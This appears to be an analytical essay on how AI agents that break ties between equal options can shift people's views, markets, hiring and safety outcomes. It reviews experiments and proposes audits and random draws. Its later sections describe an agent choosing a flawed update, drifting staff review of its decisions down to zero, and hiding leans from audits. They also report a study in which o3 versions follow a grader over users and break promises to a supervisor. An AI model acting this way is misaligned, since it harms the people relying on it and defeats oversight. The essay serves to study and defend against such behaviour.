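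The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because participants weren't randomly assigned to accept or reject suggestions, and those who rejected them all may have differed from the rest to begin with. But it suggests that a writer can reject every proposal and still be influenced, so having the final choice may protect her text better than her opinions.

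The second experiment measured the views of 1,097 participants weeks in advance to track how each person's views changed. Participants who received suggestions from GPT-4 while writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking moved toward the AI's side, while the control group did not.

Most people who saw biased suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterward, but neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this was a surprise, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. A notice that an assistant "may favor some sellers" might therefore be of little use to the office owner, though nobody has tested that.

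The experiments can't show why the shift occurs. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall. It is also unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, or grows with repeated use. These questions matter more when someone uses an assistant every day than when they use it for a single essay.

### A small bias that people learn

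In an earlier set of experiments, people made hundreds of judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants 12 faces at a time for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the 50 people in the first group answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

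The researchers trained a neural network, an AI model that learns from examples, on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. To find out why it exaggerated the bias, they trained it again on different labels. When the labels were correct apart from a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points, but when the labels were random apart from the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time.

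If 53% of the labels are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones, a network can't do better than always answering "sad", which is right 53% of the time. Ties between products could have the same effect. If buyers with no preference have picked seller A 53% of the time, a model trained to predict their next purchase can score best by always naming A.

Glickman and Sharot then had new participants work with the biased network. In each of 300 trials, participants answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs 33% of the time.

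Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's response to the same faces, changed too. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. So they had learned the network's bias and applied it to new cases, rather than simply copying its answers.

People's bias did not increase this way when they saw other people's answers instead. The difference came partly from the network's stronger bias and partly from telling participants that the answers came from an AI. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, they still became more biased, but by less.

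This is the best evidence here that an AI can change people's later judgments as well as the current one. But the task was a quick perceptual one with a correct answer, and people who think an AI is better at such a task have good reason to learn from the AI. Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate AI improved people's judgments. When two offers are equally good, there is no correct answer to learn, and the owner may pay less attention to what the assistant picks.

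### From today's tie-break to tomorrow's ranking

People's rankings of everyday options can also change after a single consultation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people rated four options before and after consulting an AI advisor. The decisions included choosing a fitness tracker and handling a fight with a close friend. One option was best, and some advisors secretly aimed to promote a worse one.

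These advisors multiplied the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight. Preferences shifted by as much as 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones, yet at least three-quarters of participants still called the advisors helpful. An advisor that can move people toward a clearly worse option can probably also make them prefer one of several options they had ranked equal.

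But an assistant that only breaks ties need not argue for its choice, as an advisor does. When it silently buys from seller A, the owner gains experience of seller A and none of seller B. Suppose each purchase makes her value that seller's paper at 5 cents more per carton. If she starts out indifferent between the sellers and the assistant buys from A once a month for 12 months, she will value A's paper at 60 cents more per carton than B's.

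If B then cuts its price by 50 cents, she stays with A, although a year earlier she would have switched to save a single cent. This is the right choice by her new ranking, but by her original ranking she loses 50 cents on every carton. The zero-loss proof assumes that she has only one ranking, so it can't be used to decide which should count. With a uniform draw, she would have bought from each seller about six times, and on average neither would have gained an advantage.

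Some of this change would be perfectly sensible. If seller A has delivered on time for a year, she has learned something useful about it and may reasonably pay a little more to avoid an unknown seller. A longer study would have to separate this kind of learning from the influence of the assistant. It could assign people at random to four groups, with a coin flip deciding which seller to favor for each person in the first three:

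- An assistant always buys from the favored seller when offers tie, and explains why.
- An assistant does the same but gives no explanation.
- A fixed rule sends every tied order to the favored seller, and participants know that a coin flip chose it.
- A new random draw settles each tie.

Comparing the fixed rule with the repeated draw would show the effect of experience with one seller. Comparing the silent assistant with the fixed rule would show whether it matters that people think an AI made the choice, and comparing the two assistants would show what the explanations add.

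The researchers would need to record each person's ranking in private before the assistant did anything. They should do this twice, a few weeks apart, because some rankings change on their own. They could also measure how large a discount would make each person switch sellers, much as Buecheler and colleagues did with AI agents. Otherwise a preference worth 1 cent would look the same as one worth $5.

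After several months, researchers would take the assistant away and repeat the measurements, immediately and again some months later. They would also include new sellers that resemble the old ones, to test whether participants had learned a general bias, as people did with the faces. Asking participants whether the assistant had influenced them would not be enough, since most of the analysts and essay writers gave little sign of knowing they had been influenced.

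Such a study would also need many more people than the trial with the analysts. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average share who choose the favored seller. If p is about 50% and the researchers want to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, they need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in all.

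## Do small leans change outcomes across a whole population?

Suppose AI agents book a million meals at two restaurants, A and B, that every diner ranks equal. If the agents choose A 60% of the time, A gets 600,000 bookings and B gets 400,000, even though no diner would have been better off at the other restaurant. If the agents picked at random with equal odds, the two totals would almost always be within 3,000 of each other.

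Compared with an even split, A has gained 100,000 bookings from B, so the lean moves money between restaurants without making diners worse off. That changes if B can't pay its rent from 400,000 bookings and closes. The gap can also grow if later diners copy earlier ones, or if the software that lists restaurants treats past bookings as a sign of quality. Researchers have studied such effects in recommender systems for much longer than in AI agents.

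### A small gap in score, a large gap in attention

When a recommender system ranks items with almost equal scores, the order matters because people pay far more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes a website that ranks six applicants for a software job. Three men have scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means 77% of the employers who run the search would consider that applicant relevant. The average gap between the men and the women is only 0.03.

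A common formula gives the applicant in position j an exposure of 1/log(1 + j). With logarithms to base 2, the first applicant gets 1, and the others get 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The men average 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, roughly the gap between the men's 64% share of the total and the women's 36%. The average woman gets about 45% less than the average man. Singh and Joachims point out that the difference in scores could itself come from bias in just 3% of employers.

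If the website shuffled the six applicants for every search, each would get an average exposure of 0.55. Employers would lose very little, because the sum of each applicant's score multiplied by their exposure would fall by less than 1%. The possible orders are therefore nearly tied for employers, but the choice among them matters a great deal to the applicants.

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes a way to measure how well such shuffling works. A system that varies the order can give equally relevant items almost equal exposure, but a single overall score may not show whether a few of those items account for most of the remaining shortfall in exposure.

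### When early success feeds on itself

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight separate "worlds", in which every song started with no downloads.

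In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently, and a song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The songs were not equally good, so the experiment doesn't isolate what happens after a tie.

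Muchnik and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, come closer, because they randomly assigned artificial votes to comments on a news website. They manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months (MIT News, *How online ratings affect your judgment*). An artificial upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The upvoted comments were no better on average than the others, so the upvote caused the difference. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed them while others corrected them.

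A simple model shows how much a head start can matter. Suppose each new diner chooses restaurant A with a probability equal to A's share of all bookings so far. If both restaurants start with one booking, A's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If A starts with six bookings and B with four, A ends up ahead about 75% of the time. So an AI agent that makes only the first ten bookings could have a lasting effect. Making those ten choices at random with equal odds would give both restaurants the same chance of getting ahead, but it wouldn't keep them level afterward.

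Feedback of this kind can hurt customers too. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports a later experiment with an artificial music market, in which false information about popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

### Reordering what people read

Three recent field experiments changed people's social media feeds and measured their political attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in Science in 2025 under a new title) used a browser extension to reduce or increase the number of hostile political posts people saw. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative algorithms with the platforms' own. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*,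 Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one.

| Experiment | Participants and length | Main effect | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 10 days | Feelings toward the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts and 2.5 degrees colder with more, on a 100-degree scale | Reposts, likes, time on X |
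| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, six months | Gap between feelings toward one's own party and the other 1.5 degrees smaller | Well-being, news knowledge, empathy, support for partisan violence |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after switching to the algorithm, no change after switching away | Polarization, party identification |

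Much of this evidence comes from changes to which posts people saw, not just their order. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down for one group, but for the other they inserted posts from other participants' feeds. X's algorithm also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Stray and colleagues tested five algorithms, of which two only reordered posts. The one that moved constructive posts up had no significant effect on polarization. The one that also moved insults and outrage down reduced the researchers' polarization index by 0.042 standard deviations, but the difference between the two results was not statistically significant.

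The reordered posts weren't equal for the users either. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility, and people who saw fewer of them reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while reading. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* likewise finds that X amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values.

For a platform that cares only about engagement, however, some of these posts may have been nearly tied. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Such a platform could let its software order the posts either way and see no difference in its engagement figures, while its users came to like or dislike their political opponents a little more. Most users wouldn't notice, since 74% of participants said the extension had not affected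 their experience.

Removing a lean may not undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching the algorithm off. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. Among a million similar users, that would be 55,000 people. But only about a quarter of participants had started with the chronological feed, and the effect may not carry over to everyone else.

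Search results can also influence people who have no firm view. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, recruited 1,137 Americans without strong opinions about artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of sexual orientation. In each of three experiments, participants had up to 15 minutes to search the same 30 web pages on one topic. One group's results began with the pages that favored one side, another group's results were in the reverse order, and a control group's results alternated between the two sides.

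Epstein and Li report relative increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% in choices of the favored side. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the number of people who chose the favored side rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, an increase of about 13 percentage points. The other two increases were about 15 and 10 percentage points.

The participants were nearly undecided, but the pages were far from equal. The researchers had sorted them by how strongly they favored one side. The result therefore supports the worry about agenda-setting more than the one about tie-breaking. The data also date from 2016 and come from paid online workers using a mock search engine, and nobody checked whether the shifts lasted.

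### Platforms and sellers that exploit the same lean

Someone who knows an AI agent's lean can try to profit from it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a store with six sellers, a platform and an AI agent that shops for consumers. The platform decides whether to rank products by quality or by what sellers pay, and which products get a badge. The sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the agent. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds without communicating, while the agent's biases stay fixed.

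In the simulation, consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) falls by 27% if only the platform learns and rises by almost 10% if only the sellers do. If both learn, it falls by 37%, far more than the separate effects would suggest. Higher-quality sellers can invest more in their descriptions, which helps consumers as long as the platform ranks by quality. When the platform sells the top places, worse products can appear there.

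The size of the loss depends heavily on the numbers Affonso assumed. The agent adds 1.30 to the score of the product listed first, which makes the agent 3.7 times as likely to choose it as an identical product in the middle of the list. By the paper's formula, quality and price raise the best product's score only about 0.05 above the worst product's, so in equal positions the agent would choose the best product only about 6% more often.

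Affonso's evidence for a strong position effect comes from the mock store described earlier, but position mattered much less in the tests where two products differed only in price.

The simulated agent chooses so poorly that its bias can help the consumer. Her average surplus would be about 0.14 if the agent picked at random, but she gets 0.19 even when the platform and sellers both exploit it. In the baseline she gets 0.30, largely because an honest platform lists the best product first and the agent favors the first product. The 37% loss, from 0.30 to 0.19, is therefore measured against a market in which the agent's bias helps her.

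The platform's behavior also follows partly from the setup, since the platform earns money only from sellers' payments and loses nothing when consumers get bad products. The general pattern is more robust. Affonso found it with several learning methods, and the extra harm from joint learning was still 10.6 percentage points after he tripled the weight the agent gives to quality. This extra harm almost disappeared when he removed the agent's biases.

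These products weren't tied, because the best gives the consumer a surplus of 0.41 and the worst leaves her 0.12 worse off than buying nothing. The simulation is mainly a warning about agents that take worse offers. Even if the products were equal, sellers would have a reason to pay for first place and might raise their prices to cover the cost.

### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

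Even when an employer ranks two applicants equal, the choice between them can decide whether someone gets a job. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six mid-sized language models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each one, the model had to recommend one of two candidates described as equally qualified, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", for an interview. The share of recommendations that went to the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Llama 3.1 was the most balanced, at 41%.

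This test isolates gender unusually well, because the models knew nothing else about the candidates. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) used a more realistic test, in which 22 models compared two CVs for the same job. Nearly all of them favored candidates with female names across 70 professions, according to the literature review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026).

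The lean also depends on how an employer uses the model. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI decisions about people* describes a similar preference for female names when models choose between two matched CVs. When models rated each CV separately, their ratings were closer to equal. An employer could probably remove much of the lean by having the model score candidates one at a time, then drawing lots among those who tie.

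A candidate whom an AI favors in a tie can still be recommended for lower pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares identical CVs with women's and men's names. The models were up to three times as likely to hire the women but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for men.

Leans can also involve things that employers have no reason to check, such as which language model helped write a CV. In simulations of 24 occupations, *AI self-preferencing in algorithmic hiring* finds that candidates who used the same language model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who submitted human-written CVs. Simple measures that target a model's ability to recognize its own writing cut this bias by more than half.

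### Do different leans cancel out?

If some models favor men and others favor women, their leans might cancel out across the economy. The results from India offer some support. If half of employers used Ministral and half used Gemma, women would get about 44% of the recommendations, even though each model is extremely one-sided.

Rozado's results count against this, because nearly all the models he tested leaned the same way. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that the direction of the lean may depend on how the employer frames the task and words the job description. If so, employers who copy the same prompt could get the same lean even from different models.

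A model can also choose two groups equally often overall and still treat them unequally. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model so that it recommended women for exactly half of the jobs. The models still steered men and women into different occupations. Most recommended women for lower-paid jobs, with wage gaps from about 9% to 57%, while one recommended them for better-paid jobs.

For an individual candidate, it matters even more whether employers' systems favor the same person. Suppose Gina and Hugo are equally qualified and apply to the same ten employers, each of which interviews one of them.

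- If each employer tosses a coin, the chance that Gina gets no interviews is 1 in 1,024.
- If each employer's system independently favors Hugo 60% of the time, the chance is about 0.6%.
- If all ten use one system that always gives the same answer about this pair, and it is equally likely to favor either of them, the chance is 50%.

The shared system has no average lean toward men or women, yet it leaves one of the two with nothing every time. More generally, let p be the chance that an employer picks a given candidate, n the number of employers, and ρ the correlation between any two employers' choices. The variance in the share of employers that pick her is

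p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the number of employers grows, which is the canceling out that optimists expect, but the second term doesn't. If p is 50% and the correlation ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below about 16 percentage points, however many employers there are. With no correlation, it would be 5 points for 100 employers.

Some evidence suggests that ρ is above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) finds that different models make strongly correlated mistakes, and warns that employers could systematically screen out the same applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of exclusion across employers. In the tool-choice tests, five of seven models tended to favor the same services. But models may make the same mistake because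 a question is hard, so correlated errors don't show how often models would break a true tie the same way.

Researchers could measure this directly by giving the same tied pairs of candidates to the hiring systems that employers use. Testing 1,000 pairs on 20 systems, with 10 runs each, would yield 200,000 choices. Repeated runs would separate a stable lean from random variation, and swapping the names and the order of the CVs would help to identify its cause. The researchers would need the employers' own prompts and settings. They would also need each system's share of applications in each occupation, because 20 systems provide little variety if one of them handles 80% of the applications.

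Researchers would also need records that follow the same applicants across employers. If five employers each independently reject half of a group of equally qualified applicants, about 3% of the group will be rejected by all five. If 15% were, that would suggest the decisions are linked, unless the employers had all noticed a real weakness that the researchers' measure of qualifications missed. Researchers would have to run the same test on human recruiters. In experiments with CVs that are identical except for the name, recruiters have long favored some names over others, so AI systems add to the problem only if their choices are more biased or more closely correlated than those of the people they replace.

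## Could tie-breaking alone lead to catastrophe, and would a lean be noticed?

A biased choice between two paper sellers might put one of them out of business, but that is far from a catastrophe. An agent that only breaks ties can't add a dangerous option, so any much worse outcome has to come from an option already in the tie. If the tie includes such an option, the agent could contribute to severe harm in several ways.

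| Route | What the agent must know | Choices needed | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tied option hides an irreversible consequence | Which option it is | One | Keeping irreversible options out of ties; a random draw only lowers the odds |
| A long series of ties drifts in one direction | Only the direction | Often hundreds | Comparing each change with the starting point |
| Many copies share a lean | Nothing | One per user | A separate draw for each user, or a cap on any supplier's share |

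Suppose a power company ranks two software updates equal because both passed its tests, but one has a flaw that would let attackers destroy equipment. If the company chose by coin toss, it would install the flawed update half the time. An agent that knew about the flaw and wanted the damage would install it every time, which doubles the risk.

A drift can remove the safeguards that would reveal it. Suppose a company's staff review all of an AI system's decisions, and its managers always consider it just as good to review one percentage point fewer. If an agent always picks the lower figure, all review ends after 100 ties. The agent needs only a consistent preference for less review, not a plan to end it. A rule that staff must always review at least 95% of decisions would stop the drift after five ties.

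A lean shared by many agents can be dangerous even when every tie is exact. Suppose 10,000 companies each rank two security products equal, and each product has a 1% chance of failing disastrously in a given year. If all the companies' agents choose the same product, all 10,000 have a 1% chance of being hit together. If half choose each product and the failures are independent, that chance falls to 0.01%. Each company's own risk is 1% either way, so none of them has a reason to object.

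### What twenty ties can add up to

Twenty ties between two options allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 courses of action, but many of these have the same result. If the office owner's assistant splits twenty paper orders between two sellers, the sellers care mainly about how many orders each gets, so for them there are only 21 results. About 74% of the courses give seller A between 8 and 12 orders. The owner uses up the paper either way, so for the owner every course may have the same result.

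The number of ties matters more if one particular combination of choices is dangerous. Suppose an industrial accident happens only if twenty controls are all in the wrong position, and the operators rank the two positions of each control equal. Tossing a coin for each control would cause the accident about one time in a million. An agent that knew the combination could cause it every time. It could multiply the risk by about a million, even though it can at most double the chance of the wrong position in any single tie.

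To do this, the agent has to foresee the results of its choices. If it can identify the wrong position of each control 90% of the time, it gets all twenty right 12% of the time. At 60%, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. All twenty ties also have to arise. The operators may move a control themselves, or stop ranking the positions equal when something looks odd. They could also rank whole combinations instead of single positions. A drift in one direction takes much less foresight, because an agent can miss several steps and still get most of the way.

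### Where leans might point

An agent can lean toward one option without having a motive to favor it. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), a mathematical study of learning from rewards, includes a case with two nearly equal options and several much worse ones. Unless the system learns very slowly, it effectively picks one of the two better options at random and then sticks with it.

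Leans that arise this way should point in different directions in different models. That fits some of the results in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), where most models were biased in emotional choices but did not all lean the same way. But in other tasks, most models did lean the same way. For example, nearly all of them preferred an option described in positive terms to one with a "10% failure rate".

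Some leans may favor AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between items based on two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. Both described the same item, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The table shows how often the models, and a small group of people, chose the description written by GPT-4.

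| Item | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people is rough because only 13 people took part. The gap disappeared for film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5. Yu (2025) suggests in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models may be responding to style rather than recognizing that an AI wrote the text. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that experts typically write product descriptions and paper abstracts, whereas Wikipedia's volunteer editors wrote the human-written film summaries.

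The models don't seem to favor their own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. But for people who write their own descriptions, a shared taste for model-written text may be worse than each model favoring its own, because they would be at a disadvantage with every model.

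Language models may also be biased in favor of AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%.

A model might also lean toward whatever it expects to earn a high score. In one common kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to please the grader instead of the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with choices that have no correct answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks around text in Python code, where both work the same way.

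The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred single quotes and users who preferred double quotes, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use single quotes and the second will use double quotes. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more strongly than earlier ones.

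Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents said the opposite. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

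These results come from one training run, short tasks and beliefs the researchers planted. The models had also learned that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the other option, so they were overriding a preference rather than breaking a tie. This makes the finding more worrying, because a model that does this doesn't limit itself to ties. Such a model would probably also follow the grader when the user has no preference, but the experiment didn't test that.

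Neither Laurito and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues show a model using ties to pursue a long-term plan. A preference for AI-written text or high scores would lead to catastrophe only if it happened to favor the dangerous options, or if someone exploited it.

### If people delegate almost everything

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seeks power. They argue that all three serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because all three depend on people's work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor.

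If AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that don't. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to serve its citizens. Those companies can also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to reverse.

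Kulveit and colleagues list choosing suppliers among the decisions that businesses may hand over to an AI. But an owner who still ranks her suppliers keeps most of her influence, because a seller has to match the best offer to get her order. She loses that influence if she marks more and more offers as equal because she no longer wants to compare them.

Critics doubt that the process would go so far. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) finds the scenario most convincing when AI systems are misaligned or a small group of people ends up with power. Davidson argues that people who own capital would still receive income even if nobody earned wages, and expects that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged. This objection is strong where the harm is visible, but people can't respond to a lean they haven't noticed.

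In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen sees no real argument that enough AI systems would collude against people. But Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion, and systems with the same lean can act alike without coordinating. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the resistance and conflict expected from people who are losing power.

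*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. An owner who can still change her ranking or dismiss her assistant does not meet that standard. Tie-breaking alone falls well short of it unless the ties concern the means of regaining control, as in the company that gradually stopped reviewing its AI system's decisions.

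### Why nobody complains

If the assistant always picks seller A when A and B tie, the owner has no reason to complain, so the developer gets no feedback from her to use in the retraining that makes low-stakes mistakes tolerable. The developer can infer from her satisfaction that she finds seller A acceptable, but not that the assistant favors it. Seller B might complain, but it knows only that its sales have fallen, not how many of the lost orders were ties.

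Ordinary training has the same gap. Suppose a model picks offer A 60% of the time and offers B and C 20% each. Its trainers give A and B one point and C nothing. Many training methods also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. With a standard penalty of this kind, the best policy chooses option x with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × e^(u(x)/τ),

where π₀(x) is the starting probability, u(x) is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this result to prove that no option disappears completely. It also means that A stays three times as likely as B, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. Once C is very rare, the model chooses A about 75% of the time and B about 25%.

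Without the penalty, the lean can grow. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that in an idealized model of training, the ratio between two options changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B.

Here p is an option's current probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average reward. The average in the example is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both A and B. The rate is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is positive, so A's lead over B grows even though both earn the same reward. By the time C's share has fallen to 1%, A's has risen to about 90% and B's has fallen to about 9%. Without a worse option, a would be zero for both and the original lean would not change.

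Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each option's reward by how often the model chooses it. B would then earn more per choice than A until the model chose both equally often. But developers would have to decide they want an even split, and user complaints give them no reason to.

### How many choices reveal a lean

Since complaints won't reveal a lean, someone has to count the choices. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant favors either of two sellers when their offers tie. In a two-sided 5% test, an assistant with no lean has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. A power of 80% means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a lean of a given size. The number of choices needed is

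n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

This is the formula in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute. Here p₀ is the share with no lean (0.5), and p₁ is the share the auditor wants to be able to detect. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.8416 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a 60/40 lean,

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.8416 × 0.4899]² / 0.1² ≈ 194.

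For a 52/48 lean,

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.8416 × 0.4996]² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900.

With 194 choices, the auditor would report a lean if seller A got 83 or fewer orders, or 111 or more. An owner with one tied order a month would need 16 years to collect that many choices, and about 400 years to detect a 52/48 lean. A company with 20,000 tied orders a year could detect either lean within three months. An auditor who suspected in advance that the assistant favored A could use a one-sided test. By the formula in SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, that test needs only 153 choices to detect a 60/40 lean.

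These figures assume that the choices are independent and that the lean never changes, so real audits usually need more choices. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, the results for products and films varied about four to seven times as much as chance would predict. In three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Collecting more choices in one run doesn't remove this variation, so an auditor should spread the test over different days, products and wordings.

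A habit of picking the first item can also hide a lean. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first item 80% of the time and otherwise chooses AI-written text 90% of the time. If an auditor shows every pair in both orders, the model chooses AI-written text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time. The auditor needs about 305 choices to detect a 58/42 lean, compared with roughly 10 for a 90/10 lean.

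Averages can also hide a lean that appears only in rare, important cases. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 ties are important. If the agent always picks the same side in those 10 and chooses evenly in the rest, that side's expected share of all the choices is 50.05%, which no ordinary audit would distinguish from chance. Auditors should therefore test important choices separately. Højmark and colleagues warn that their measurements apply only to the kinds of situations they tested, and found that some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

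### Removing the discretion or auditing it

When options are truly tied, it is usually easier to replace the agent's choice with a random draw than to audit its choices. The draw has to happen outside the model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

A random draw keeps a lean from affecting any choice, including the first, but an audit can find a lean only after the agent has acted on it many times. That delay may be acceptable for paper orders, where the owner can change assistants and lose little. It is not acceptable for the power company, because a single choice could destroy its equipment. With a draw, the company would still install the flawed update half the time, so it also needs better tests.

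Before the draw, the company could also ask the agent to report any differences between the updates. If the agent mentioned the flaw, the updates would no longer tie, and engineers could check whether the report was true. This uses the agent's knowledge without letting it choose, although the agent could still keep quiet about the flaw.

Auditing remains useful when people want the agent's judgment, or when the agent decides which options count as tied. In the second case, the agent could avoid the draw by finding a trivial difference between two equal offers. An auditor should check how often it does this and which seller benefits.
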